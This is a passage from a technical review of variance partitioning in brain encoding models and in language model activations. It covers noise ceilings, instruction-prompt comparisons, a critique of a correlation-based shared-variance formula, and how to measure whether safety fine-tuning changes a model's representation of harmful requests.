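A larger penalty α shrinks the weights more. Researchers try a range of values and keep the one that gives the best predictions on data left out of the fit. A set of 985 features usually needs a large penalty to prevent overfitting, while a set of one or two features needs almost none. If a joint model uses a single α for all features, a value large enough for the big set can suppress the small set's contribution, as de Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*.

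Suppose that a standardised harm label explains 10% of the variance across 300 requests, and that a researcher adds 985 features of word meaning that are uncorrelated with it. Ridge regression with a single penalty α multiplies the label's least-squares weight by 300 / (300 + α). If α is set to 2,700 to suit the word features, the label keeps a tenth of its weight and explains only 1.9% of the variance instead of 10%. Its unique share would be far too small because it has the same penalty as the word features.

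Banded ridge regression avoids this by giving each feature set its own penalty. For m feature sets it minimises

‖y − X₁β₁ − … − X_mβ_m‖² + α₁‖β₁‖² + … + α_m‖β_m‖²

where y holds the responses, X₁ the features in the first set and β₁ their weights. In the example, the search could settle on a penalty near zero for the label and 2,700 for the word features, and the label would again contribute almost 10%. A very large penalty can also switch off a useless set, which makes it less likely that the joint model predicts worse than one of its parts. The disadvantage is the search itself. Trying 20 penalties for each of three feature sets means 8,000 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of sets.

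### The noise ceiling

A person's brain never responds in quite the same way twice, and the scanner adds noise of its own. No feature of the stimulus can predict this variation. The noise ceiling is the share of variance that a perfect model could explain, and researchers estimate it by repeating the same stimulus. LeBel and colleagues split the repeats into two halves and correlate the responses. In terms of variance, their formula is

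ceiling = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. If r is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.67, and a model that explains 20% of the measured variance has explained 30% of what any model could. Many voxels are much noisier. De Heer and colleagues played their test story twice, and the two responses correlated at only about 0.12 on average in the left auditory cortex. By the same formula, a voxel with that correlation has a ceiling of about 0.21.

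Researchers usually divide their scores by the ceiling (or by its square root if the score is a correlation). The result is unreliable in noisy voxels. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, give the example of a voxel with a ceiling of 0.0001, where a correlation of 0.07 would be corrected to 7, although no correlation can exceed 1. They therefore discarded every voxel with a ceiling below 0.04.

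Within one voxel, the correction divides every part of the partition by the same number, so it cannot change which part is largest. It matters for comparing brain regions and for deciding whether the unexplained variance is noise or signal that the features don't capture.

### Three accounts of the scene areas

Three regions of the human brain respond more strongly to places than to objects. Researchers disagreed about which property of a scene drives these responses, and Lescroart and colleagues compared three candidates. They coded 1,386 photographs for Fourier power (the amount of coarse and fine detail at each orientation, in 9 features), the distance to the main objects as judged by human raters (5 features), and the categories of objects present (19 features). Four people had viewed the photographs in a scanner. The researchers fitted their models on responses to 1,260 of the photographs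 and tested them on the other 126, which each person had seen 12 times. With only 33 features in total, they could use ordinary least squares, which they preferred because penalized regression makes a variance partition harder to interpret.

All three feature sets predicted the responses quite accurately. Object categories predicted best in two of the scene areas, and in the third they did not differ significantly from distance. Most of the variance that any one set explained was shared by all three, although prediction scores alone would have favoured the category account. Only object categories explained any variance uniquely, but Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for favouring any of the accounts. The method did separate the accounts in other brain areas. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, only Fourier power explained any variance uniquely, and in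 an area that responds to faces, only object categories did.

The feature sets shared variance even though features in different sets correlated at only 0.11 on average, ignoring sign. Some of the features that drive the scene areas were more closely related; the label "sky", for example, correlated at 0.39 with one of the far-distance ratings. To test whether this mattered, the researchers simulated 761 voxels with the real features and two sets of weights. Every feature set had a unique share of the variance when the weights were partly random, but most of the variance was shared when the weights were those estimated from the scene areas. A partition may therefore fail to separate two predictor sets with a low average correlation if the response depends on the particular features that overlap.

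The lack of a unique share for Fourier power is also weak evidence that the scene areas don't respond to it. Nasr and Tootell had earlier found that one of these areas responds more to horizontal and vertical detail than to oblique detail, even in pictures of simple shapes rather than scenes. Lescroart and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because correlations between features in the photographs made a unique contribution look shared, or because the response to simple shapes may not carry over to natural scenes. They recommend new sets of natural photographs in which the rival features vary as widely as they do in nature but correlate less.

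### From sound to meaning

De Heer and colleagues separated rival feature sets for speech more successfully. Seven people listened to ten stories, which the researchers described with 80 features of sound, 22 of articulation and 985 of word meaning. They then calculated a three-way variance partition for each voxel.

In the left auditory cortex, the three feature sets predicted brain responses about equally well, with noise-corrected correlations of 0.24 for sound, 0.27 for articulation and 0.26 for meaning. Variance partitioning showed that sound's unique share of the variance was largest in the part of the auditory cortex closest to the middle of the brain, meaning's was largest nearest the side of the head, and articulation's was largest in between. The order was the same in both hemispheres of all seven people. Sound and meaning shared little variance, but most of the variance that articulation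 explained was also explained by sound, meaning or both. Outside the auditory and speech areas, meaning predicted responses far better than the other two (0.23 in the left hemisphere, against 0.07 for articulation and 0.04 for sound).

Some joint models predicted the test story worse than one of their own feature sets did alone, which produced negative parts. This happened most often when the researchers added a small feature set to the large set for meaning. They corrected the negative parts by adjusting the seven R² values in each voxel by the smallest amounts that made every part zero or more. In simulated data, this correction reduced the error considerably, but it would also erase any shared part that is negative because of suppression rather than noise.

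### Residuals and stacking

Some researchers use the residual method, which removes the overlap between feature sets before predicting brain responses. To find what word meaning contributes beyond the letters on the screen, they first predict the meaning features from the letter features, then use only the prediction errors (the residuals) to predict the response. With ordinary least squares and unlimited data, the residuals explain exactly the variance that partitioning attributes uniquely to meaning, but the two methods can disagree with limited data and ridge penalties.

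*Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings* (Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on simulated data, where the right answer is known. Variance partitioning slightly overestimated unique variance, and the residual method tended to underestimate it. The paper also tested both methods on recordings of people reading stories. Features of word meaning predict responses in the visual cortex during reading, presumably because different words also look different on the screen. With 26 letter counts as the competing features, both methods removed most of this spurious prediction. With 4,028 features of visual motion, variance partitioning removed more of it than the residual method did. The residual method did worst when its first step used ridge regression, because the penalty leaves some of the overlap in the residuals, where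 it is counted as unique information. The comparison covers only pairs of feature sets, and the test on real recordings assumes that word meaning should explain nothing in the visual cortex.

Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, address joint models that predict worse than their parts. They fit a separate ridge regression to each feature set, rather than one regression to all the features, and take a weighted average of the predictions. The weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and minimise the error on held-out portions of the training data. In their tests on brain data, the stacked model predicted at least as well as the best single feature set, while the ordinary joint model often did not.

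Requiring the stacking weights to add up to 1 distorts the partition when feature sets contribute independently. For example, if a harm score and a length measure are uncorrelated and explain 0.36 and 0.25 of the variance, together they explain 0.61 and their shared part is zero. The best weighted average of their two predictions explains only 0.46, which lowers the harm score's unique share from 0.36 to 0.21 and creates a spurious shared part of 0.15. Stacking is therefore better suited to feature sets that largely duplicate one another, such as neighbouring layers of a network, than to factors that an experimenter has made independent.

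Lin and colleagues also propose structured variance partitioning, which uses known relations between feature sets to reduce the number of comparisons. A full partition of ten layers would have too many parts to interpret. But each layer is computed from the one before it, so a researcher can limit the analysis to a few questions based on this order, such as whether later layers predict anything that earlier ones do not.

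### How much simple features explain

Researchers often measure how well a language model's activations predict brain responses, and call the result the model's brain score. High scores have led some researchers to suggest that language models and brains process language in similar ways. Feghhi and colleagues used variance partitioning to check what the scores depend on.

GPT2-XL predicts brain responses better than chance even before training, when its weights are still random. Feghhi and colleagues found that a sentence's length and its place in the passage accounted for 98% of the variance that the untrained network explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. They represented each sentence by the sum of its token activations, which builds up with sentence length even without training, and the untrained network also encodes each token's position in the text. This explanation is simpler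 than that of some researchers, who had taken the untrained network's predictions as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like.

For the trained network, these two features and a vector for each word that is the same in every context accounted for 81% and 90%. Representations of word senses and sentence structure added a little more. GPT2-XL's brain score on these data therefore hardly depends on richer information about language, though the model may still have such information. The experiments had 384 and 243 sentences, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

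Newer studies also find that interpretable features account for most, but not all, of the variance that models explain in brain recordings. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients listening to a podcast. Simple features of sound, speech sounds, grammar and meaning accounted for over 95% of the variance explained by the earliest layers of three speech models, and over 75% of that explained by the latest layers. The part unique to the speech models grew with layer depth and model size. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) compared a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B with ratings of words on 65 properties, such as whether they relate to motion or fear. The ratings accounted for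 71% of the variance that the layer explained. The remaining 29% may partly reflect context, because the layer drew on at least 256 preceding words and the ratings on only ten.

### When the construction of a predictor reverses the result

A unique share depends on how well the competing features predict, so a change in the way researchers construct one feature set can change what another appears to contribute. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, demonstrated this with recordings from two people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. They asked how much visual features add to the prediction once the regression already contains a written description of the photograph:

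contribution of vision = r(vision + text) − r(text)

Here r is the noise-corrected correlation between predicted and measured responses. The descriptions were either short captions or longer narratives, and a language model turned each into a vector. For the scene areas, the table shows how much more vision contributed with captions than with narratives.

| Descriptions compared | Words in each | Person 1 | Person 2 |
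|---|---|---|---|
| One caption and a full narrative | 10 and 41 | +0.012 | +0.015 |
| Four captions and a full narrative | 42 and 41 | −0.031 | −0.023 |
| One caption and the opening of a narrative | about 10 each | −0.121 | −0.116 |
| One caption and a passage from inside a narrative | about 10 each | −0.141 | −0.135 |

In the first row, narratives seem to capture more than captions do of what the scene areas get from vision. The difference changes sign when the descriptions are about equally long, although the photographs, brain responses and visual features were the same throughout. Nadolskis and colleagues also compared the joint and text-only scores separately, before subtracting one from the other. In the first comparison, the joint models' scores with captions and with narratives differed by less than 0.001. Nearly all of the apparent difference in what vision added came from the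 text-only models, which predicted better with the longer text.

Length may not fully explain the result, because the four captions also come from several writers and are repetitive. Even so, the result shows that each regression's score needs to be reported along with the difference between the scores. In another check, the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in every description with unrelated words. The difference between captions and narratives remained in areas that respond to faces and bodies, so those words alone cannot explain it, but it changed sign again in the scene areas.

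The same problem could arise with prompt factors. A researcher could code harmfulness as a yes-or-no label or as a graded rating. If the ratings differed from topic to topic, the share of variance explained only by topic would depend on that choice.

### What a unique share can establish about the brain

An encoding model can show that a feature set predicts a brain response without showing that the brain computes those features. Lescroart and colleagues found that photographs of fruit and vegetables were associated with higher V1 responses in their models, but they think it unlikely that V1 represents those categories. Such photographs probably differ from others in contrast and fine detail, which V1 does respond to. Variance partitioning helped here because one of the competing feature sets was Fourier power, which left object categories with no unique share of the explained variance in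 V1.

Variance partitioning cannot rule out the influence of properties that nobody measured. De Heer and colleagues were surprised by how much variance word meaning uniquely explained within the auditory cortex, and considered whether listeners had paid more attention to emotional passages. If so, these voxels should all have favoured the same kinds of words, but their preferences varied as much as those in other parts of the brain, which counts against a single effect of attention. The researchers could not rule out intonation, which was not among their features and is known to affect responses in a nearby region.

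### The brain as a reference signal

Variance partitioning divides up the variance of a measured quantity, called the reference signal. In this research, the reference signal is the brain response, which has three properties that make the results easier to interpret.

Participants' brain responses to the photographs do not depend on how researchers later code the images, so replacing Fourier power with object categories leaves the recordings unchanged. A feature set that predicts the responses therefore matches something that exists independently of it.

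The brain response is also the same for every model being compared. Feghhi and colleagues scored the trained and untrained GPT2-XL against the same voxels and sentences. The total variance was identical, so any gap between the two scores had to come from the networks' activations. Researchers can compare different prompts given to a single model in the same way. Nadolskis and colleagues could also trace the reversal to the text descriptions because the recordings stayed fixed.

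Finally, the noise in a brain response can be measured, so a low score can be compared with the best score any model could reach. In Kolling and Toneva's study, the layer of LLaMA2-7B explained only 3.9% of the variance on average. The study included only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4. Even if that threshold is a correlation rather than a share of variance, a perfect model would have explained at least 16% of the variance. Noise may account for most of the unexplained variance, but the layer still failed to explain at least three-quarters of what a perfect model would have explained.

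## Partitioning brain responses between the prompts given to one model

A language model's activations depend on its instructions as well as on the text or picture it processes. One model can therefore produce several competing feature sets for the same stimulus, one for each prompt. Partitioning a brain response between these feature sets is closer to the proposed test of safety fine-tuning than comparing different models, because the test also compares prompts.

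### Ten instructions about the same photographs

*Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)* (Oota, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) studied three models that accept both images and text (InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and IDEFICS). All three had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned to carry out requests. The researchers gave each model ten instructions about the same photographs. These included requests for a caption, the dominant colour, any visible food, the number of animals, and how the living things and objects were interacting.

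The brain data came from four people, who each viewed 10,000 photographs three times in an fMRI scanner. For each person, the researchers trained their regressions on 9,000 photographs that only that person saw, and tested them on 1,000 that all four saw. The participants never received the model's instructions, so the brain response to a photograph was the same whichever instruction the model was given.

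The model wrote an answer for every photograph and instruction. The researchers averaged its activations over the generated words, reduced the resulting 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response in the visual cortex. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured responses, divided by a noise ceiling estimated from how well one participant's responses predict another's. Scores reached about 0.8 in areas that respond to places and about 0.6 in early visual areas.

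Oota and colleagues partitioned the responses between two instructions at a time to keep the number of parts manageable. For InstructBLIP, the shared part ranged from 0.289 (dominant colour and food) to 0.446 (captioning and "What is in this image?"). They concluded that most of the explained variance is shared, and that the models could differentiate better between instructions.

Captioning had the largest shared part on average, 0.385 across its nine pairs. The researchers call it an umbrella category, because writing a caption already involves answering many of the other questions. "What is in this image?" was almost as broad, at 0.381. The food instruction had the lowest average, 0.309, which the researchers attribute to photographs of food overlapping little with most other categories of photograph. The average could also be low because this instruction predicts brain responses less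 well by itself. The shared part cannot exceed the weaker instruction's own score unless adding a feature set makes the prediction worse.

In some brain areas, the instructions did differ in how much unique variance they explained. In one participant's extrastriate body area, which responds to pictures of bodies, the food instruction explained no variance beyond what captioning explained, while captioning still explained some unique variance. This is plausible, because a list of food contains little information about the people in a photograph. The instruction about the dominant colour explained more unique variance than captioning in early visual cortex, but less in higher visual areas.

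### Thirteen instructions about films

A follow-up, *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025), used brain responses from four people watching films with sound. It tested six instruction-tuned video models with 13 instructions and two audio models with five. The prompt made a clear difference; for example, the average score for Qwen2.5-VL, a video model from Alibaba, was 0.746 with task instructions and 0.639 without a prompt.

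The instruction that gave the best predictions also varied by region. The request to summarise the storyline did best in 28% of voxels in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in memory for events. The question about the characters' emotions did best in 26% of voxels in the middle frontal gyrus, which the researchers associate with reasoning and emotional integration.

The researchers then partitioned the responses between pairs of video instructions and reported each part as a percentage of the joint score. Across the whole brain, the shared part was 92% for the instructions to recognise actions and to link events, but only 50% for the instructions to answer a question about the people in the video and to recognise objects and scenes.

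### Subtracting correlations instead of variances

Both papers calculate the shared part with the formula

shared = r₁ + r₂ − r₁₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the normalised correlations for the two instructions and r₁₂ is the normalised correlation for both together. Variance partitioning requires the squares of these numbers:

shared = r₁² + r₂² − r₁₂²

Suppose two independent predictors each correlate at 0.5 with a brain response. Each explains 0.25 of the variance, and together they explain 0.50, so their joint correlation is √0.50, or 0.71. The variance formula gives a shared part of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0, which is correct because the predictors are independent. The correlation formula incorrectly gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.71 = 0.29.

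The error is systematic. If the predictors are independent, r₁₂² = r₁² + r₂², so r₁₂ is smaller than r₁ + r₂ whenever both predict something. The correlation formula counts the difference as shared. If the two predict equally well, this supposedly shared part is 41% of the joint score.

The text and appendices of the photograph study never mention squaring. The released code might square the correlations before subtracting them, so it is unclear how much the error affects the published values. The effect could be large. Suppose that captioning and "What is in this image?" each score 0.6 alone. If their shared value of 0.446 was calculated from unsquared correlations, their joint score is 0.754. Squaring the three scores gives a shared part of 0.15 out of a total of 0.57, or 27%, whereas the correlation formula gives 59%. If each instruction scores 0.5 instead, squaring gives a shared part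 of 63%. The paper shows the scores for single instructions only in charts, so readers cannot tell from the shared values alone which case applies.

The percentages in the follow-up are easier to convert. If the shared part is 50% and the unique parts are 25% each, each instruction alone scores 75% of the joint correlation. The corrected shared part is then 0.75² + 0.75² − 1, or about 13% of the jointly explained variance. The next table applies this conversion to four pairs of instructions for Qwen2.5-VL. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over voxels and people, and they are valid only if the researchers used the formula as printed.

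| Pair of video instructions | Shared, as published | Shared, after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions; linking events | 92% | 84% |
| Summarising the story; describing emotions | 69% | 42% |
| Question about people; recognising objects and scenes | 50% | 13% |
| Recognising objects and scenes; ordering events in time | 47% | 8% |

Squaring keeps the pairs in the same order, but the shared part often no longer makes up most of the variance. When two instructions predict about equally well, the published figure has to exceed 73% before more than half of the variance is shared. Pairs that include recognising actions, describing the video in detail or linking events generally pass this threshold. Of the 45 pairs formed by the other ten instructions, 41 have a shared part above 50% in the published whole-brain figures, but none does after squaring. If the conversion is right, the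 instructions' predictions of brain activity are more distinct than the paper suggests.

In *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025) scanned eight people during about three hours of natural conversation each. They partitioned the variance in brain responses between a language model's activations for what the participant said and its activations for what the participant heard. The activations for what the participant said explained more unique variance when the model received 1 to 4 seconds of context, and those for what the participant heard explained more with 16 to 32 seconds.

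Yamashita and colleagues note that a partition is usually reported in R², but they report the square roots of the parts to match the correlations in the rest of their paper. For the two independent predictors above, each unique part would be 0.5 and the shared part would be 0. These parts don't add up to the joint correlation of 0.71, but the method doesn't create a false overlap.

### What the design could show about fine-tuning

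The partitions in both studies by Oota and colleagues compare prompts within models that were already instruction-tuned. To find an effect of training, a researcher would have to repeat the partition in the base model. In the photograph study, the researchers did part of this by giving the same instructions to BLIP-2, the model from which InstructBLIP was built, but they compared the two models' brain scores without partitioning them. InstructBLIP predicted the visual cortex better, and its advantage was larger for the question about interactions than for captioning.

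BLIP-2 also wrote different answers, tending to produce a caption, a colour name or "yes" or "no" whatever the instruction. Since the researchers averaged activations over the generated words, the difference in brain scores may partly reflect the difference in answers.

This would be a serious problem in a study of safety fine-tuning. Suppose a tuned model responds to a harmful question about each of 1,000 photographs with "I can't help with that". Activations averaged over the same five words would vary much less between photographs, so they would probably predict responses in the visual cortex poorly. The unique part for that question would then shrink even if the model processed the question exactly as before.

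Recording activations at the last token of the prompt would avoid this problem, but the method would still miss any effect that is the same for every photograph. If an instruction shifts all the activations by one fixed vector, the differences between photographs stay the same, and so do the correlations with the brain. A harmful request might shift the activations in this way.

The method also detects only features of the activations that help predict visual cortex responses. For example, fine-tuning might double the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless requests along a direction unrelated to anything the participants saw. The regression would give that direction a weight near zero before and after fine-tuning, so the partition would barely change. An unchanged partition would therefore be weak evidence that safety fine-tuning had changed only the model's outputs.

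### Brain fit and ability

Brain scores often rise with a model's capability, but a higher score is not simply a sign of a more capable model. In *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured ability by whether a model's activations for a Chinese sentence were closer to those for its correct English translation than to those for four altered versions. They measured brain fit by predicting the brain responses of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*.

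Instruction tuning improved translation matching in all five pairs (p = 0.031, the lowest value possible in a one-sided permutation test on five pairs). The correlation with brain responses also rose. Lei and colleagues call this rise significant in their introduction, but only a trend toward significance in their results. With so few pairs, the test may have missed a real improvement in brain fit.

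The film study found a more consistent gain. Oota and colleagues gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of two video models the same prompt, "Describe the video", and the tuned version had the higher brain score in every layer. From the early layers to the late ones, the average gain fell from 0.177 to 0.139 in Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 0.093 to 0.110 in InternVL-8B. The features again came from the generated answers, so these gains do not show whether tuning changed how the models process the video or only how they describe it.

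To separate a model's fit to brain responses from its ability, Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B to keep predicting words in a text while making their activations worse at predicting the brain responses of people reading it. This adversarial training could have damaged the models by itself, so as a control they trained other copies in the same way but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the text.

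The procedure lowered brain fit for most participants without a detectable loss in word prediction, the ability that the training protected. In BERT trained on a chapter of *Harry Potter*, for example, brain fit fell significantly for six of the eight participants, while word prediction did not differ significantly from the control. Merlin and Toneva used only the models for these six participants in their further tests.

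The altered models did, however, perform worse overall than the controls on more than 200 linguistic datasets, which test what probes can read from the activations. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weaker for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on a second set of stories. Training that increased brain fit led to better results than the control in every setting. The experiments separate brain fit from word prediction, but not from linguistic ability in general. A change in brain score after safety fine-tuning could therefore reflect a gain or loss in language processing that has nothing to do with harmfulness.

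None of these studies partitions brain responses between prompts before and after safety fine-tuning. Yamashita and colleagues come closest to the before-and-after comparison, because they repeated their core analyses with the version of their model from before instruction tuning. The tuning data included Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, but covered much more than safety. They found consistent results but do not say whether these analyses included the variance partition, which separated speaking from listening rather than one prompt from another.

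In the film study, Oota and colleagues also compared prompts before and after instruction tuning without using brain data. They measured how similar the 13 video instructions were in wording, and how similar Qwen2.5-VL's activations were when it followed each instruction on the same videos. In one late layer, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.78 in the base model but only 0.14 in the tuned one. Instruction tuning had apparently made the activations depend less on the wording of the request, though some of the difference may again come from the answers the two versions wrote.

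## Using a model's own activations as the reference signal

Partitioning the variance in brain responses can reveal a change in a model only if the change affects how well the model's activations predict those responses. Using the prompt factors to predict the activations instead removes this restriction. The analysis then measures the model directly, but it no longer has a reference that stays the same before and after fine-tuning.

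### Sums of squares for two crossed factors

In the running example, suppose that each combination of topic and harmfulness (or cell) has the same number of requests. The activation for request k on topic i at harm level j is then exactly the sum of five vectors:

x_ijk = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij + e_ijk

Here μ is the mean over all requests. The topic effect a_i is the mean for topic i minus μ, and the harm effect b_j is the mean for harm level j minus μ. The interaction c_ij is what is left of the cell's mean after subtracting μ and both effects. The remainder e_ijk is the difference between a single request and the mean of its cell. Squaring the lengths of these vectors and adding them up over all requests gives

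SS_total = SS_topic + SS_harm + SS_interaction + SS_remainder

where SS_total is the sum of squared distances from μ. Dividing each term by SS_total gives its share of the variance.

For example, suppose that an activation has only two numbers and that each cell holds one request.

| Topic | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Door | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Email account | (1, 5) | (5, 5) |

The overall mean is (2.5, 3). Harmful requests average (4, 3), so the harm effect is (1.5, 0). Email requests average (3, 5), so the topic effect is (0.5, 2). Adding both effects to the mean predicts (4.5, 5) for the harmful email request. The actual value is (5, 5), which leaves an interaction of (0.5, 0). Over the four requests, the sums of squares are 17 for topic, 9 for harmfulness and 1 for the interaction, out of a total of 27.

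The terms add up because the design is balanced, so the products of different effects cancel when summed across requests. This holds even if topic and harmfulness share directions in the activations, as in the example, where both change the first number.

A researcher has to decide whether the interaction counts towards harmfulness. In the example, the harm effect alone explains 33% of the variance. Leaving harmfulness out of the regression also removes the interaction, so the unique share of harmfulness measured this way is 37%. The choice matters because safety fine-tuning could make a model react more strongly to burglary than to email theft, and part of that change would appear only in the interaction.

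Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found that an interaction can contain a lot of information about one factor. They applied this decomposition to six language models. One factor was the word, chosen from 78 such as "walk", and the other was whether it was used as a noun or a verb. After they removed each word's mean and the average difference between nouns and verbs, a probe in Pythia-1.4B could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy (chance was 50%).

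A network can show an interaction between two factors even when its training data contains none. Houghton and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks on artificial languages in which the two factors simply added up. They detected an interaction in 45% of the runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although it usually made up less than 1% of the structure they measured.

Chance differences in wording also inflate every sum of squares, because averaging over a few requests doesn't cancel them completely. To correct for this, Houghton and colleagues split the examples in each cell in half, estimated every effect in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates instead of squaring one of them. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel on average.

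### Marginal and partial R²

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) give formulas for the R² of a factor on its own (marginal R²) and its unique share of the variance (partial R²) when the outcome is a whole vector. They trained diffusion transformers, which generate images from text, on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One of their text encoders was T5, a pretrained language model, and they partitioned the variance of the vector that T5 produces for the second shape word.

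Let X hold the vectors, one row per prompt, after subtracting the mean. Let P_f be the matrix that projects onto the columns coding factor f, P_all the matrix for all factors, and P_−f the matrix for all factors except f. Then

marginal R²(f) = tr(XXᵀ P_f) / tr(XXᵀ)
partial R²(f) = tr(XXᵀ (P_all − P_−f)) / tr(XXᵀ)

where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of a matrix, so tr(XXᵀ) is the total sum of squares. Wang and colleagues calculated both for the T5 vector and again after a small network inside the diffusion transformer had transformed it.

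| Factor | T5 vector, marginal | T5 vector, partial | Transformed, marginal | Transformed, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of second object | 51.4% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Colour of second object | 4.7% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Shape of first object | 18.9% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Spatial relation | 12.1% | 12.1% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

The four factors together explain 73.2% of the variance in the T5 vector and 53.4% after the transformation. The two values for spatial relation are equal because the prompts cross it with every pair of objects. The objects in a prompt never have the same shape, so the two shapes are correlated and share 13.9% of the variance in the T5 vector.

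The regression also gives an effect vector for each level of a factor, such as "lower left". To test whether the network uses these vectors, the researchers subtracted the vector for the stated relation from the T5 vector and added three times the vector for a different relation. The generated objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours, which could not have been predicted from a variance share alone.

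### Earlier decompositions of neural activity and text

Neuroscientists had already combined this decomposition with principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. In Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, the data came from several experiments, including recordings of 832 neurons in monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. The method first splits the recordings X into parts that depend on time alone, on the stimulus, on the animal's decision, and on the combination of stimulus and decision. For each part X_φ, it then looks for a few directions that minimise

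‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖²

where D_φ compresses the full recordings into a few numbers and F_φ expands these again. Ordinary PCA would find directions that mix time, stimulus and decision. Demixed PCA finds directions that each reflect mainly one of them, provided that every combination of stimulus and decision occurs in the data.

Time alone accounted for about 90% of the variance in the vibration experiment, and for 70–90% across the four datasets. The stimulus and the decision, which the monkeys needed for the task, accounted for only a small part. Harmfulness could likewise account for little of the variance in a language model's activations and still determine whether the model refuses.

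*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) used the same two-way decomposition for language models, with a token's position and the text it came from as the factors. The positional part had a relative size of 0.84 on web text in GPT-2 (where 1 would match all the activations after subtracting their mean), but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. If harmful requests are longer than harmless ones, their last tokens come at later positions, and part of this positional effect will look like an effect of harmfulness.

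The decomposition is easiest to interpret when the effects add up, and experiments suggest that transformers often organise their activations this way. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five independent hidden processes. After training, the activations varied in about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own subspace. Representing every combination separately would have taken 242 dimensions.

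Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested whether a program's function and its programming language contribute separately to the internal states of larger models. They estimated the change in internal state between two functions from prompts about other languages, then added it to a model's internal state for a new language. The models they selected usually wrote the intended program. Harmfulness may be less separable, because the same word can be harmless in one request and central to the harm in another.

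### Harmful words in safety-tuned models

The closest application to safety-tuned models comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each made up of a harmful word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt and recorded activations in a late layer at the last two tokens before the answer. For prompt p and word pair w, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harmful word and split the difference:

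D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw

The four parts are an average shared by all prompts and words, a part specific to the prompt, a part specific to the word pair, and an interaction between the two. The table shows their shares of the squared length of D in Qwen3.5-4B.

| Part | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Specific to the prompt | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Specific to the word pair | 0.15 | 0.16 |
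| Interaction | 0.23 | 0.30 |

These are shares of the variation left after the subtraction, not of the total variance in the activations. The subtraction removes everything the two versions of a prompt have in common, including most of the effect of its topic. The shared part μ is the consistent effect of replacing a neutral word with a harmful one. The prompt part measures how much this effect differs between prompts, so in the earlier notation it would be an interaction between prompt and harmfulness. Because each cell has only one difference, the last part also includes everything that a separate remainder would capture.

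A shared part of 30% is still far above chance. If the 2,304 differences were unrelated random vectors, the expected share would be 1/2,304, or about 0.04%, for their average, about 4% for the prompt part, and about 1% for the word part. An intervention in all eight of the study's models confirmed that the shared direction influences refusal.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models and no base models. They say their results do not show that alignment training creates the direction. The base models may already respond to harmful words in the same way, and fine-tuning may only link that response to refusal. The researchers suggest measuring the effect of each word at successive points during alignment training.

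Even a comparison with the base model would measure the effect of words more than the effect of requests, because the appended word didn't change the request. A gardening prompt with "bomb" at the end was still about gardening. In the running example, by contrast, replacing "my own" with "my neighbour's" changes what the user wants to do.

### The changing denominator

Unlike a brain response, a model's own activations can change in total variance with training, and every share has that total as its denominator. Suppose that safety fine-tuning reduces the effect of topic at some layer and makes the activations less sensitive to wording:

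| Source of variance | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 10 | 10 |
| Topic | 60 | 20 |
| Remainder | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |
| Share of harmfulness | 10% | 20% |

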